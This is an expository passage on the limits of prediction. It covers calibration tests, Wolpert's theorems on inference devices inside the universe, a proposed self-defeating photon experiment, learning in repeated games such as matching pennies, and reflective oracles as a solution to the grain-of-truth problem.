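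Stricter tests can catch forecasters who miss simple patterns. According to Foster and Vohra, a randomising forecaster can stay calibrated on the days picked out by each rule in an infinite list of rules such as "every second day" or "days after rain". The list can even include every rule that a computer can follow, but then no program could produce the forecasts, even with a supply of random numbers. If one could, another program could generate a sequence in which it rains exactly when the first program's average forecast is below one half. One of the rules on the list would pick out those rainy days, and the forecasts for them would average less than one half, although it rained on all of them.

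Calibration still has some value for decisions. Foster and Hart prove that someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast has little to regret in the long run. For example, if this person carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is 60 per cent, they could not have done much better by leaving it at home on all of those days. They might have done much better with a forecast that separated the rainy days from the dry ones.

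Passing a calibration test is also poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass with the same high probability by randomising forecasts in the right way.

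Bluffing of this kind may require enormous computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the sequence of outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if the correct factors appear and it hadn't given them a high probability. The test is quick to run because checking the factors only takes multiplication. But a forecaster that doesn't know how the sequence is generated would have to find the factors to pass, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

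## Two forecasting devices in one universe

A longer program or a faster computer lets a predictor forecast more sequences. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved limits that hold even with unlimited computing power and under any laws of physics. They depend only on the predictor being part of the universe it forecasts. Popper and MacKay had reached similar conclusions about prediction, but Wolpert calls their work informal and replaces it with a definition that also covers observation and memory.

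### What it means to infer something

Suppose that at 9 a.m. somebody asks a computer whether the sky over London will be cloudy at noon, and at 11 a.m. the computer answers yes or no. Wolpert starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. The person, the computer and the sky are all in the universe, so each history u settles three things:

- X(u), the setup, is how somebody has prepared the device, including which question they have asked it.
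- Y(u), the conclusion, is the device's answer, written as 1 for yes and −1 for no.
- Γ(u) is the quantity the question is about, which here is the state of the sky at noon.

An "inference device" is simply a pair of functions X and Y, where each answer occurs in at least one history. It infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, for every γ there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x,

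Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three histories. Applied to the weather, it looks like this:

| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be cloudy?" | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | "Will it be clear?" | No | Cloudy |
| c | "Will it be cloudy?" | No | Clear |

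The device always answers both questions correctly, so it infers the state of the sky. But its answer to "Will it be clear?" is right only because nobody ever asks this on a clear day. Wolpert accepts that the definition counts accidents like this as inference. He intends it as a minimum that any real predictor must meet, so a device that fails it would also fail a stricter standard.

The definition doesn't specify when the event happens. The device is predicting if the event comes after the answer, observing if it comes between the question and the answer, and remembering if it comes before the question. The definition also doesn't specify how the device works, so it could be a laptop, a person, or a hypothetical machine that solves the halting problem.

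### A device's own answer

No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Y equal to −1?", which amounts to "Will you answer no to this question?" The correct answer is yes if the device answers no, and no if it answers yes. So in every history with this setup,

Y(u) = −Y(u),

which is impossible because Y is always 1 or −1.

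The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic both forwards and backwards in time, as Newton's are, and we list every state the universe could be in at noon if the device answers yes at 11 a.m. If we ask the device whether the universe at noon will be in a state that is not on this list, the correct answer is yes exactly when the device says no.

More time doesn't help the device, and Wolpert points out that putting the correct answer into its program doesn't either. Somebody could build a second device to answer the questions the first can't, and a third to choose between them. But the three together are also an inference device, and they can't infer their own final answer.

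A separate device can infer the first one's answer, and it could be part of the same computer. If a computer has two screens, the second can always correctly report what the first one shows, although the second will fail on some question about itself.

### Two machines that forecast each other

Suppose somebody asks machine A, "Will B answer yes?", and somebody else asks machine B, "Will A answer no?" There are four possible histories:

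| A's answer | B's answer | Is A right? | Is B right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

A is right if the answers match, and B is right if they differ. So exactly one machine is right in every history.

The general theorem needs a condition that Wolpert calls distinguishability: every setup of one device can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose that A and B meet this condition and that each infers the other. Then A has a setup that guarantees Y_A = Y_B, and B has a setup that guarantees Y_B = −Y_A. Some history contains both setups, and in that history

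Y_A = Y_B = −Y_A,

which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates this with a rectangular grid. Each square holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, and each particle points up or down. The purple device's setup is a choice of row, and its answer is the direction of the purple particle. To infer the yellow particle's direction, it needs one row where the two particles always match and another where they always differ. The yellow device chooses a column, so it needs one column where they always match and another where they always differ. But the row where they always match crosses the column where they always differ, and the particles in that square can't both match and differ.

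The theorem allows A to infer B as long as B doesn't infer A. B can be an exact copy of A, meaning that the same combinations of setup and answer are possible for both. Wolpert gives an example with five histories in which one device infers its copy, although every combination of their setups is possible. So a device can forecast an equally capable one, but two independent devices can't each be certain to forecast the other correctly.

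#### What independence assumes

Two devices are distinguishable if each combination of their questions occurs in some possible history. This can hold even in a deterministic universe, where the past fixes both questions. Wolpert compares a device whose setup the others do not restrict to one with free will.

If something links the setups, both devices can succeed. Suppose a wire ensures that A and B always get the same kind of question. If both get "Will the other answer yes?", they are both correct if they answer yes. If both get "Will the other answer no?", they are both correct if A answers yes and B answers no.

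Three machines can all be right even if no two of their setups are linked. Suppose A forecasts B, B forecasts C, and C forecasts A. A correct answer to "Will it answer yes?" copies the next machine's answer, and a correct answer to "Will it answer no?" reverses it. If all three answers are correct, following them around the ring leads back to A's own answer, so the number of reversals must be even. If the universe allows only an even number of "no" questions, all three machines can always be right. Any two of them can still get any combination of questions, because the third question can keep the number of "no" questions even. But if all eight combinations are possible, at least one machine must sometimes be wrong. Wolpert proves the same for rings of any length.

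### Strong inference

To infer B, A only has to forecast B in the setups that happen to occur alongside its own. It is harder to forecast what B would answer in any setup someone might choose. Wolpert says that A "strongly infers" B if, for every setup b of B and for each of the questions "Will B answer yes?" and "Will B answer no?", A has a setup that forces B into b and guarantees that A's answer is correct. Wolpert modelled this definition on a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program on any input.

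A predictor can "force" its target's setup in the required sense even when someone else sets up both devices. Suppose somebody types weather data into B and gives A a copy. If we count both actions as part of A's setup, then A forces B's setup.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked. If B strongly infers A, then B has a setup b that guarantees their answers differ. If A strongly infers B, then A has a setup that forces B into b and guarantees their answers match. In any history where A has that setup, the answers would have to both match and differ.

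This proof doesn't use B's ability to force A's setup, so if A strongly infers B, B can't infer A even in the weaker sense.

Strong inference also requires A to have more setups than B. A needs a different setup for each pairing of one of B's setups with one of the two questions, so if B has 1,000 setups, A needs at least 2,000. A device with finitely many setups therefore can't strongly infer a copy of itself. Wolpert treats a computer at a later time as a copy of the same computer now if it can still do the same computations, so a finite computer can't strongly infer its later self.

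Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers every other device in its universe and infers every other quantity under consideration. A universe can contain at most one universal device, because two would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert jokingly calls this result and the theorem about independent devices a "monotheism theorem", though neither shows that a universal device exists.

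### How much the theorems rule out

Every inference device fails to infer some quantity, but as long as there are at least three possible histories, each quantity can be inferred by some device. That device may be as contrived as the weather device that nobody asks about clear skies on clear days. An article in Scientific American describes Wolpert as proving that some quantities can't be ascertained by any inference device inside the universe, which is too strong if it refers to a single quantity and ordinary inference.

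The theorem about a device's own answer also gives no reason to expect errors in ordinary forecasts, such as those about the weather, share prices or most of what people do. A reader commenting on *Laplace's Demon* argues that few people would complain about a predictor that was perfect on the stock market but failed on paradoxical questions, and this seems right. The theorem does refute Laplace's claim that nothing would be uncertain, at least for an intelligence inside the universe that has to answer every question.

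#### Forecasts that are almost certain

These theorems concern guaranteed success, and the limit on two independent devices almost disappears if they can make occasional mistakes. Wolpert shows that both can be right with a probability as close to 1 as we like, even if every combination of setups is possible. The trick is to make the troublesome combinations rare. With one choice of probabilities, 100 typical runs of his example look like this:

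| Question to A | Question to B | Runs | Answers | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will B answer yes?" | "Will A answer yes?" | 94 | Same | Both |
| "Will B answer yes?" | "Will A answer no?" | 2 | Different | B |
| "Will B answer no?" | "Will A answer yes?" | 2 | Different | A |
| "Will B answer no?" | "Will A answer no?" | 2 | Different | Both |

Each machine is right in 98 runs out of 100.

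The limit returns if each question depends on a separate toss of a fair coin. The machines then get different kinds of question in half of the runs, and in each of those runs exactly one machine is wrong. So over 100 runs they make at least 50 mistakes between them on average. If they make only 50 and split them equally, each is right 75 per cent of the time. If one is always right, the other does no better than guessing.

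Wolpert expresses this as a limit on the product of the two machines' accuracies. Accuracy here means the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, so a machine that is right 75 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 0.5. When both questions are equally likely and independent,

accuracy of A × accuracy of B ≤ 1/4.

Wolpert notes that this limit formally resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product. But Wolpert's limit comes from a count of mistakes and doesn't involve quantum mechanics.

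### A photon that defies its forecast

In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) design a laboratory version. Their predictor is a program that reads a complete description of an experiment and forecasts, by a deadline, one bit that the experiment will record. They prove that every such predictor is wrong about some experiment if the laboratory's control system can run the predictor during the experiment and act on its output.

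The experiment's control program has to give the predictor a description of the experiment, which includes the control program itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The program runs the predictor on this description, reads the forecast, and makes the experiment record the opposite bit.

In the proposed optical version, a single photon enters an interferometer. A beam splitter sends it into a combination of two paths, and a second beam splitter brings the paths back together. A phase shifter on one path determines where the photon ends up. With a phase of 0, it always reaches detector 0 if the equipment is perfect, and with a phase of π it always reaches detector 1. If the forecast is detector b, the controller sets the phase to

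φ = π(1 − b).

A forecast of detector 0 therefore sends the photon to detector 1, and a forecast of detector 1 sends it to detector 0.

The photon's path has to be long enough for the controller to finish before the photon reaches the phase shifter. If the predictor and the equipment took a microsecond, the photon would have to travel through about 200 metres of optical fibre.

The optical experiment is only a proposal. Wani and colleagues prove the theorem and calculate how large the control circuit would have to be and how often imperfect equipment would send the photon to the wrong detector. They report no data from an experiment or a simulation.

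Wani and colleagues say that an ordinary computer could in principle do the same thing, so the predictor's failure doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Choosing the forecast at random doesn't help, because the controller sets the phase only after it receives the actual forecast. The design is essentially Ismael's box with two lights, except that the box runs the predictor itself instead of having someone type in a forecast. Because the controller must receive the forecast, the result is narrower than Wolpert's theorem about two devices, which doesn't require either device to receive the other's forecast. A successful experiment would confirm that the equipment works, but the logic is already clear from Ismael's box.

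The more practical part of the paper is a design rule for control systems, which Wani and colleagues call "Gödel-safe". A system may analyse the description of the experiment it is running, record the results, and use them in later experiments. But the description must not influence any setting that can still affect the result of the current run. Ordinary sensor feedback is allowed.

Existing quantum error-correction systems already follow this rule, because they react to measurements rather than to their own programs. A future system could break it by checking its own queue of instructions and adjusting its schedule to save time. Forbidding such checks would make the system less flexible. It would rule out the experiment that is certain to defeat the predictor, but the predictor could still be wrong for other reasons. Even without the rule, a predictor might be right about nearly every experiment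 people run, since the theorem guarantees failure only on one built to defeat it.

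## Two rational players who try to predict each other

One of Wolpert's two machines was right if their answers matched, and the other was right if they differed. Matching pennies, a standard example in game theory, has the same conflict, with money at stake. Ada and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. If the pennies match, Ben pays Ada a dollar, and if they differ, Ada pays Ben a dollar. Unlike Scriven's chooser, neither wants to falsify a forecast for its own sake, but each gains by predicting the other's choice and loses if the other predicts theirs.

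Suppose Ben works out that Ada will show heads. He shows tails and wins. If Ada works this out too, she switches to tails, which gives Ben a reason to switch to heads, and so on. The players can escape the cycle with a mixed strategy, a rule that picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. If Ben shows heads with probability q, then on average

heads earns Ada q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns her 1 − 2q.

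She should show heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below. She earns the same either way, and so is willing to toss a coin, only when q is exactly one half. The same is true of Ben. So the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, is for both to show heads half the time.

In equilibrium, Ada can't forecast which side of the penny Ben will show next, but she can correctly forecast the probability of each side. She can calculate these probabilities because she knows what the dollar is worth to him and expects him to play the equilibrium.

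### Prizes of unknown value

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) change the prizes in this game from dollars to snacks, and neither player knows how much the other likes the snacks.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ada shows heads | Ben buys Ada an ice cream cone | Ada buys Ben a coke |
| Ada shows tails | Ada buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Ada a milk shake |

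They play once a day, and their tastes never change. Both are rational, in the sense that they choose whatever has the highest expected value given their forecasts. To begin with, suppose they care only about the current day. The first ten days go like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
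| Ben | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

Ben seems to be alternating, so Ada forecasts tails for day 11 and decides to show tails herself. But if Ben is a good predictor, he expects this and shows heads, so her forecast is wrong. Whenever both players choose a definite action, the loser has forecast badly, because a good forecast would have led them to choose differently. So both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

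Suppose it is Ben, and that after these ten days he thinks Ada will show heads with probability 0.127. He is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. Writing u for the value he puts on each outcome, this means

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

For example, if the chips are worth 1 to him and buying either prize for Ada costs him 1, the coke must be worth exactly 1.619/0.127, or about 12.748. If it is worth any more to him, he is certain to show tails, and if it is worth any less, he is certain to show heads.

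Ben can't adjust his forecast until the equation holds, because his own tastes carry no information about Ada's and so don't affect what he expects her to do. His forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and what he has seen. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible histories, so there are at most that many forecasts he could be making. For each forecast, the equation holds at only one exact value for the coke. If his tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of hitting any of these values is zero. The same is true for Ada, and for every other day. So, with probability one, neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them forecasts badly every day. Foster and Young credit this argument about shortsighted players to James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that such players can't learn to play a mixed equilibrium.

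### The theorem

Foster and Young's own contribution covers players who care about the future, and so might use more sophisticated strategies. They say that a player learns to predict if the average squared error of the forecasts goes to zero:

(|p₁ − q₁|² + |p₂ − q₂|² + … + |p_T − q_T|²)/T → 0 as T grows.

Here pₜ is the set of probabilities that the player forecasts for round t, and qₜ is the set that the opponent actually uses. A player can therefore meet this standard while making bad forecasts forever, provided they become rare enough. Calibration alone isn't enough to meet it.

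The theorem has four conditions:

1. Two players repeat a game with finitely many actions, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability.
2. Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Both players know how chance makes the draw, but each sees only their own payoffs.
3. Each player chooses the best possible plan given their forecasts. They may discount future rounds at any rate, so they can be patient or impatient.
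4. The players forecast by any rule that depends only on the actions they have seen.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds however much computing power the players have.

Patient players complicate the proof because they might settle into a system of threats and rewards that involves no chance and is easy to predict. To rule this out, suppose that both players learn to predict. There must then be a long stretch of rounds in which both are almost certain to forecast well. Either player can expect to roughly break even by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so neither can expect to win more than a tiny amount. But if Ada were nearly certain to show heads in some round, Ben would foresee it and win almost a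 whole prize. So both must randomise throughout the stretch. Ada must then be exactly indifferent between showing heads in all these rounds and showing tails in all of them, but Foster and Young prove that there is zero probability that her payoffs make her indifferent.

The result also extends beyond contests if the random amounts follow a normal distribution. Because that distribution has no upper or lower limit, the random amounts can turn any finite game into one much like matching pennies. For almost every draw of the payoffs, there is then some probability that a player never learns to predict.

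#### What an outside observer can see

The theorem is about the players' own forecasts. Foster and Young point out that an observer may still find regularities in the play, including average frequencies that approach the equilibrium. One rule that produces this convergence is "fictitious play", in which each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the probabilities for the next round and chooses the best reply.

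Suppose Ada and Ben use this rule for dollar stakes, and each starts with a slight expectation that the other will show heads, worth half of one past observation. Ben then shows tails for 3 rounds, heads for 7, tails for 11, heads for 15, and so on. His share of heads slowly approaches one half, as in equilibrium, and so does Ada's forecast. But Ben never randomises, and an observer who noticed that each run is four rounds longer than the last could predict every choice he makes. Ada misses this pattern because she looks only at the totals, so she treats Ben like a fair coin.

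So two rational players can be easy for an outside observer to predict. They would stop being easy to predict if the observer told Ada about Ben's pattern, because she would start winning and it would change.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves what sounds like the opposite of Foster and Young's theorem, which came eight years later. It considers players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by the rules of probability. A strategy here is a complete plan for what a player will do after every possible history. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy that the opponent has actually chosen. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players will eventually forecast each other accurately, and rational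 players will end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose Ada thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that Ben tosses a fair coin every round, a 1 per cent chance that he always shows heads, and a 1 per cent chance that he always shows tails. If he always shows heads, then after ten rounds she gives "always heads" a probability of 91 per cent and forecasts heads with a probability of about 96 per cent. The true hypothesis comes to have most of the probability for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor succeeds.

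Together, the two theorems imply that, for almost every pair of tastes in the snack game, at least one player's beliefs contain no grain of truth. Foster and Young show how easily this happens. Suppose each player is sure that the other is tossing a biased coin and considers every bias possible. If the players did toss such coins, each would learn the other's bias. But each player's best reply is almost always to choose heads or tails outright, and that choice changes as the evidence comes in. So neither player tosses a coin, and each plays in a way the other had ruled out. Nachbar, who discusses the same example, remarks that it is as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

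### Nachbar's conditions

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that any reasonable list of possibilities has the same fault, even if the players know each other's payoffs.

Nachbar starts with three strategies for matching pennies with dollar stakes: toss a fair coin every time, always show heads, or always show tails. If each player gives all three some probability, each will learn to predict an opponent who uses any of them. But none of the three uses what a player learns. Ada would do better to see Ben's first penny and copy it in every later round, and Ben would do better to show the opposite of Ada's first penny in every later round. Neither plan is among the three, so each player follows a plan the other had ruled out.

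Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on, Ada always shows heads, Ben always shows tails, and Ben wins every round. He has correctly concluded that she always shows heads. Ada has seen one head followed only by tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so she concludes that he is tossing a fair coin. Every plan is equally good against a fair coin, so she has no reason to change hers and attributes her losses to bad luck.

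Adding the copying plan to the list doesn't help, because the best reply to the longer list is more complicated still. A list of every possible strategy would contain every best reply, but no beliefs would let a player learn to predict everything on it, because for any forecasting rule there is a strategy that does the opposite of what the rule forecasts. Nachbar asks whether there is a list in between for which each player can learn to predict any strategy on the list and also has a best reply that is on it.

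A Nash equilibrium meets both requirements if the list contains only the equilibrium strategies. But then the players have agreed on what to expect before they start, and learning has nothing left to explain. To exclude lists rigged in this way, Nachbar requires the method of drawing them up to be neutral, which means that:

1. It doesn't depend on the payoffs.
2. It treats both players alike, and doesn't depend on what the actions are called.
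3. If it includes a strategy, it also includes trivial variants, such as the same strategy with tails in place of heads.
4. Giving a player more actions doesn't shorten that player's list.
5. If it includes a strategy that randomises, it also includes at least one definite strategy that the randomising might produce.

A list is neutral if it contains every strategy below some limit of complexity, such as every strategy that remembers only the last ten rounds, or every strategy that a finite computer program can carry out.

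Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet both requirements for a neutral list in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games. The proof is a diagonal argument. Because the lists are neutral, for every definite strategy on Ada's list, Ben's list contains one that makes the same calculation and then shows the opposite side, so it beats her every time. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this her strategy's "evil twin". If Ada can learn to predict everything on Ben's list, she can learn to predict the twin and would then stop using her strategy, so it can't have been a best reply to her beliefs. This rules out every definite strategy on her list, and the randomising ones too, because a mixture is a best reply only if every definite strategy it might produce is also a best reply.

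There are exceptions. If one action is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does, an impatient player can repeat it without forecasting anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, so for impatient players "always betray" is a best reply to any beliefs. Nachbar also says only that learning may fail, not that it must or is likely to. Two players could happen to start with beliefs that suit each other, but the proof shows that open-mindedness alone does not guarantee that players will learn to predict each other.

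#### Does a player have to expect an evil twin?

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar demands too much, because players need only learn to predict opponents who are themselves acting sensibly. For example, suppose two people approach each other in a corridor, and both win if they pass without bumping into each other. The evil twin of any strategy would bump into it every time, but then the twin would lose too. A rational opponent who could foresee the collision would step aside, so a player can reasonably give the evil twin zero probability. Norman proves that rational learning is possible in many games of this kind under the weaker requirement.

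Matching pennies isn't one of them, because the evil twin wins every round of that game and a rational opponent would be glad to play it. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from conflicting interests than from rationality, and two players who want to coordinate may still be able to learn to predict each other.

Another solution is to design a class of strategies that includes the best replies to the strategies in the class. Later researchers developed this approach using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

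### Players who are only roughly rational

In the snack game, a difference of one part in a billion between heads and tails is enough to make Ben show one of them for certain. Real players are not so exact, and Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, argues that Foster and Young's impossibility depends on this. Noguchi's players always give every action some probability, and they favor the better one more strongly as its advantage grows. One rule of this type, for players who care only about the current round, is

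probability of heads = 1/(1 + e^(−κd)),

where d is the expected advantage of heads over tails and κ measures how sharply the player responds. With κ = 10, a player shows heads about 52 per cent of the time if heads is better by 0.01, and 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.5.

Suppose the winner gains 1 from every prize and the loser loses 1, except that Ada gains 1.2 from the ice cream. If both players follow this rule with κ = 10, they can both forecast correctly, with Ada showing heads 50.2 per cent of the time and Ben 47.6 per cent. Neither has to be exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Ben does slightly better with tails at these probabilities, but he gives up less than 0.005 a round by mixing instead of always showing tails.

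An exactly rational player's reaction jumps from heads to tails as the forecast passes the point of indifference, whereas a roughly rational player's reaction changes smoothly, so a fixed point exists. The two kinds of electorate that read a poll differ in the same way. Roughly rational players still have to find the fixed point. Noguchi shows how to construct initial beliefs that lead them to it, within any margin of error and whatever their payoffs, as long as their play is close enough to optimal. Neither player has to know the other's payoffs. But the beliefs are designed for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that roughly rational players with ordinary beliefs would learn to predict each other.

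The 2003 paper extends Nachbar's result to players who randomise and settle for strategies that are only approximately best. Noguchi reconciles the two results by pointing out that Nachbar's first requirement is broad. Under it, a player must be able to predict every opponent on the list while using any strategy on their own list, including strategies they would never choose. Noguchi's players have to predict each other only along the course the game takes.

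#### Trial and error

Foster and Young found ways around their theorem by giving up exact rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), each player adopts a hypothesis about the opponent and plays an almost best reply to it. From time to time, the player compares the hypothesis with the opponent's recent play and, if they fit badly, replaces it with a new one chosen at random. With suitable settings, play is close to equilibrium nearly all the time. According to an earlier version of the paper, every player whose best reply depends on the opponent also learns to forecast the opponent to within a small error.

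Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, go further and describe players who don't forecast at all. A player draws each action from a hat of tickets marked heads or tails. Occasionally the telephone rings, and the distracted player picks an action without looking in the hat. At the end of the day, the player compares the average winnings from each action during calls with the average from the hat. If some action earned clearly more during calls than the hat did, the player picks another hat, perhaps at random, and otherwise keeps the same one.

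If two players follow this rule with suitable settings, then after enough time they are very likely to be close to a Nash equilibrium on any given day, in any finite game. Neither has to know that there is an opponent. They find the equilibrium by chance and then stay near it for a long time, because neither sees a reason to change strategy. They don't know that they have found it, and eventually they leave it and have to search again.

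The random search could take a very long time. With two actions and 100 tickets in each hat, each player has 101 possible hats, which makes 10,201 pairs. With five actions, each player has about 4.6 million possible hats, which makes about 21 trillion pairs. Foster and Young offer the rule as a contribution to theory, not as a description of how people behave.

Experiments and random changes of mind also help players who start with wrong beliefs get close to an equilibrium. In *Almost-rational learning of Nash equilibrium without absolute continuity*, the players' beliefs contain no grain of truth, but the players have a very small chance of revising beliefs that perform badly. The probability that they are near an equilibrium approaches one.

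*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) models artificial traders that have the same beliefs about the world but limited, possibly unequal, computing power, which determines how complex their strategies can be. Traders that are almost rational reach a stable equilibrium, in which nobody trades, only if one has slightly more computing power than the other. If their power is identical, they may never reach one.

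## Players who share an oracle about one another's programs

Suppose Ada and Ben let two programs play matching pennies for them. Each program has the other's source code and unlimited time. Ada's program could forecast Ben's by running it, but if Ben's program does the same, each runs a copy of the other, which runs another copy, and so on forever, so neither program ever shows a penny. Exact forecasts would lead to a contradiction anyway, because whichever program forecast a loss would show the other side of its penny. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs that don't use an oracle, and these two would use one.

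*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that avoids these problems. It answers questions about probabilities involving programs that may consult the same device, and in borderline cases it may answer at random.

### Which answers the oracle must give

Each question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks, "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins and may consult the oracle itself. Suppose for now that M always stops and outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it answers every such question as follows:

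| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always yes |
| Below p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random with any fixed probability |

The oracle makes a new random draw each time, even if a program repeats a query. A program can estimate a probability by having the oracle compare it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries are enough to estimate it to within about a thousandth.

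Suppose a program has a 30 per cent chance of outputting 1, a 50 per cent chance of outputting 0, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues construct switches from yes to no at a single point in between. If that point is 0.4, the oracle answers as if the program always stopped and had a 40 per cent chance of outputting 1.

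### A program that does the opposite

A contrarian program can ask the oracle, "Is the probability that I output 1 greater than 1/2?" It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. There are three possibilities:

- If 1 − a is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then a = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
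- If 1 − a is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then a = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and it is consistent if it answers yes half the time.

So every reflective oracle answers this question like a fair coin, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

A more elaborate program that asks the same question twice and outputs 1 unless both answers are yes does no better. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², which must equal 1/2 by the same reasoning. The oracle therefore answers yes about 71 per cent of the time, and the program is still equally likely to output 0 or 1.

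This program resembles Dawid's contrarian weather, for which every forecast is wrong. But the weather responds to the exact number forecast, whereas the program gets only a yes or a no, chosen at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. In the drawing of voters' reactions to a poll, such random answers would in effect fill a jump with a vertical line, so the curve would have to meet the diagonal.

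The forecast of 50 per cent is correct even though the program can obtain it before acting. But it doesn't indicate which digit the program will output this time.

A reflective oracle has to answer correctly about all programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other. To show that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists every program's output probabilities and the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question. They correct each entry using the others. When a program's output probability exactly equals the threshold p in a question, several corrections are allowed, so each table leads to a set of corrected tables. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table belongs to its own set of corrected tables, and this table describes a reflective oracle.

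### How players use the oracle

A player can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Let u₁ be the expected value of heads and u₀ the expected value of tails, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program E that imagines the round with each choice and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

E's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. If heads and tails are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the player loses nothing by following it.

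In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a and b be the probabilities that Ada and Ben show heads. Ada's program E outputs 1 with probability b, and Ben's outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The oracle's answers are consistent only if a and b are both 1/2, as in the game's equilibrium. The simulation does not go on forever, because the imagined Ben consults the oracle instead of running Ada's program.

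Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle makes the players play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. For example, if two people in a corridor can pass by both keeping left or both keeping right, one oracle makes them keep left and another makes them keep right, although their reasoning is the same in both cases.

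### A class that contains its own best replies

These players face a single round and can ask about each other's programs. In a repeated game, players may not know each other's programs and have to learn from what they see. Kalai and Lehrer proved that they will learn if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Meeting this condition requires a class of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that class.

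*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the class contains only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent betrays them, and then betray forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also one of them. But if the class also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be outside the class.

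Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with coin tosses and a reflective oracle. It includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. They show in three steps that it also contains best replies to its own strategies.

The construction starts with a list of all the programs. Some never produce an action, and no ordinary program can filter these out. But the oracle treats every program as if it always produced an action, so each program on the list corresponds to a complete strategy.

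They then represent a player's beliefs as a weighted average of these strategies, as Solomonoff's predictor does with computable hypotheses. Unlike Solomonoff's average, this one belongs to the class it averages over, because the programs in that class can use the oracle.

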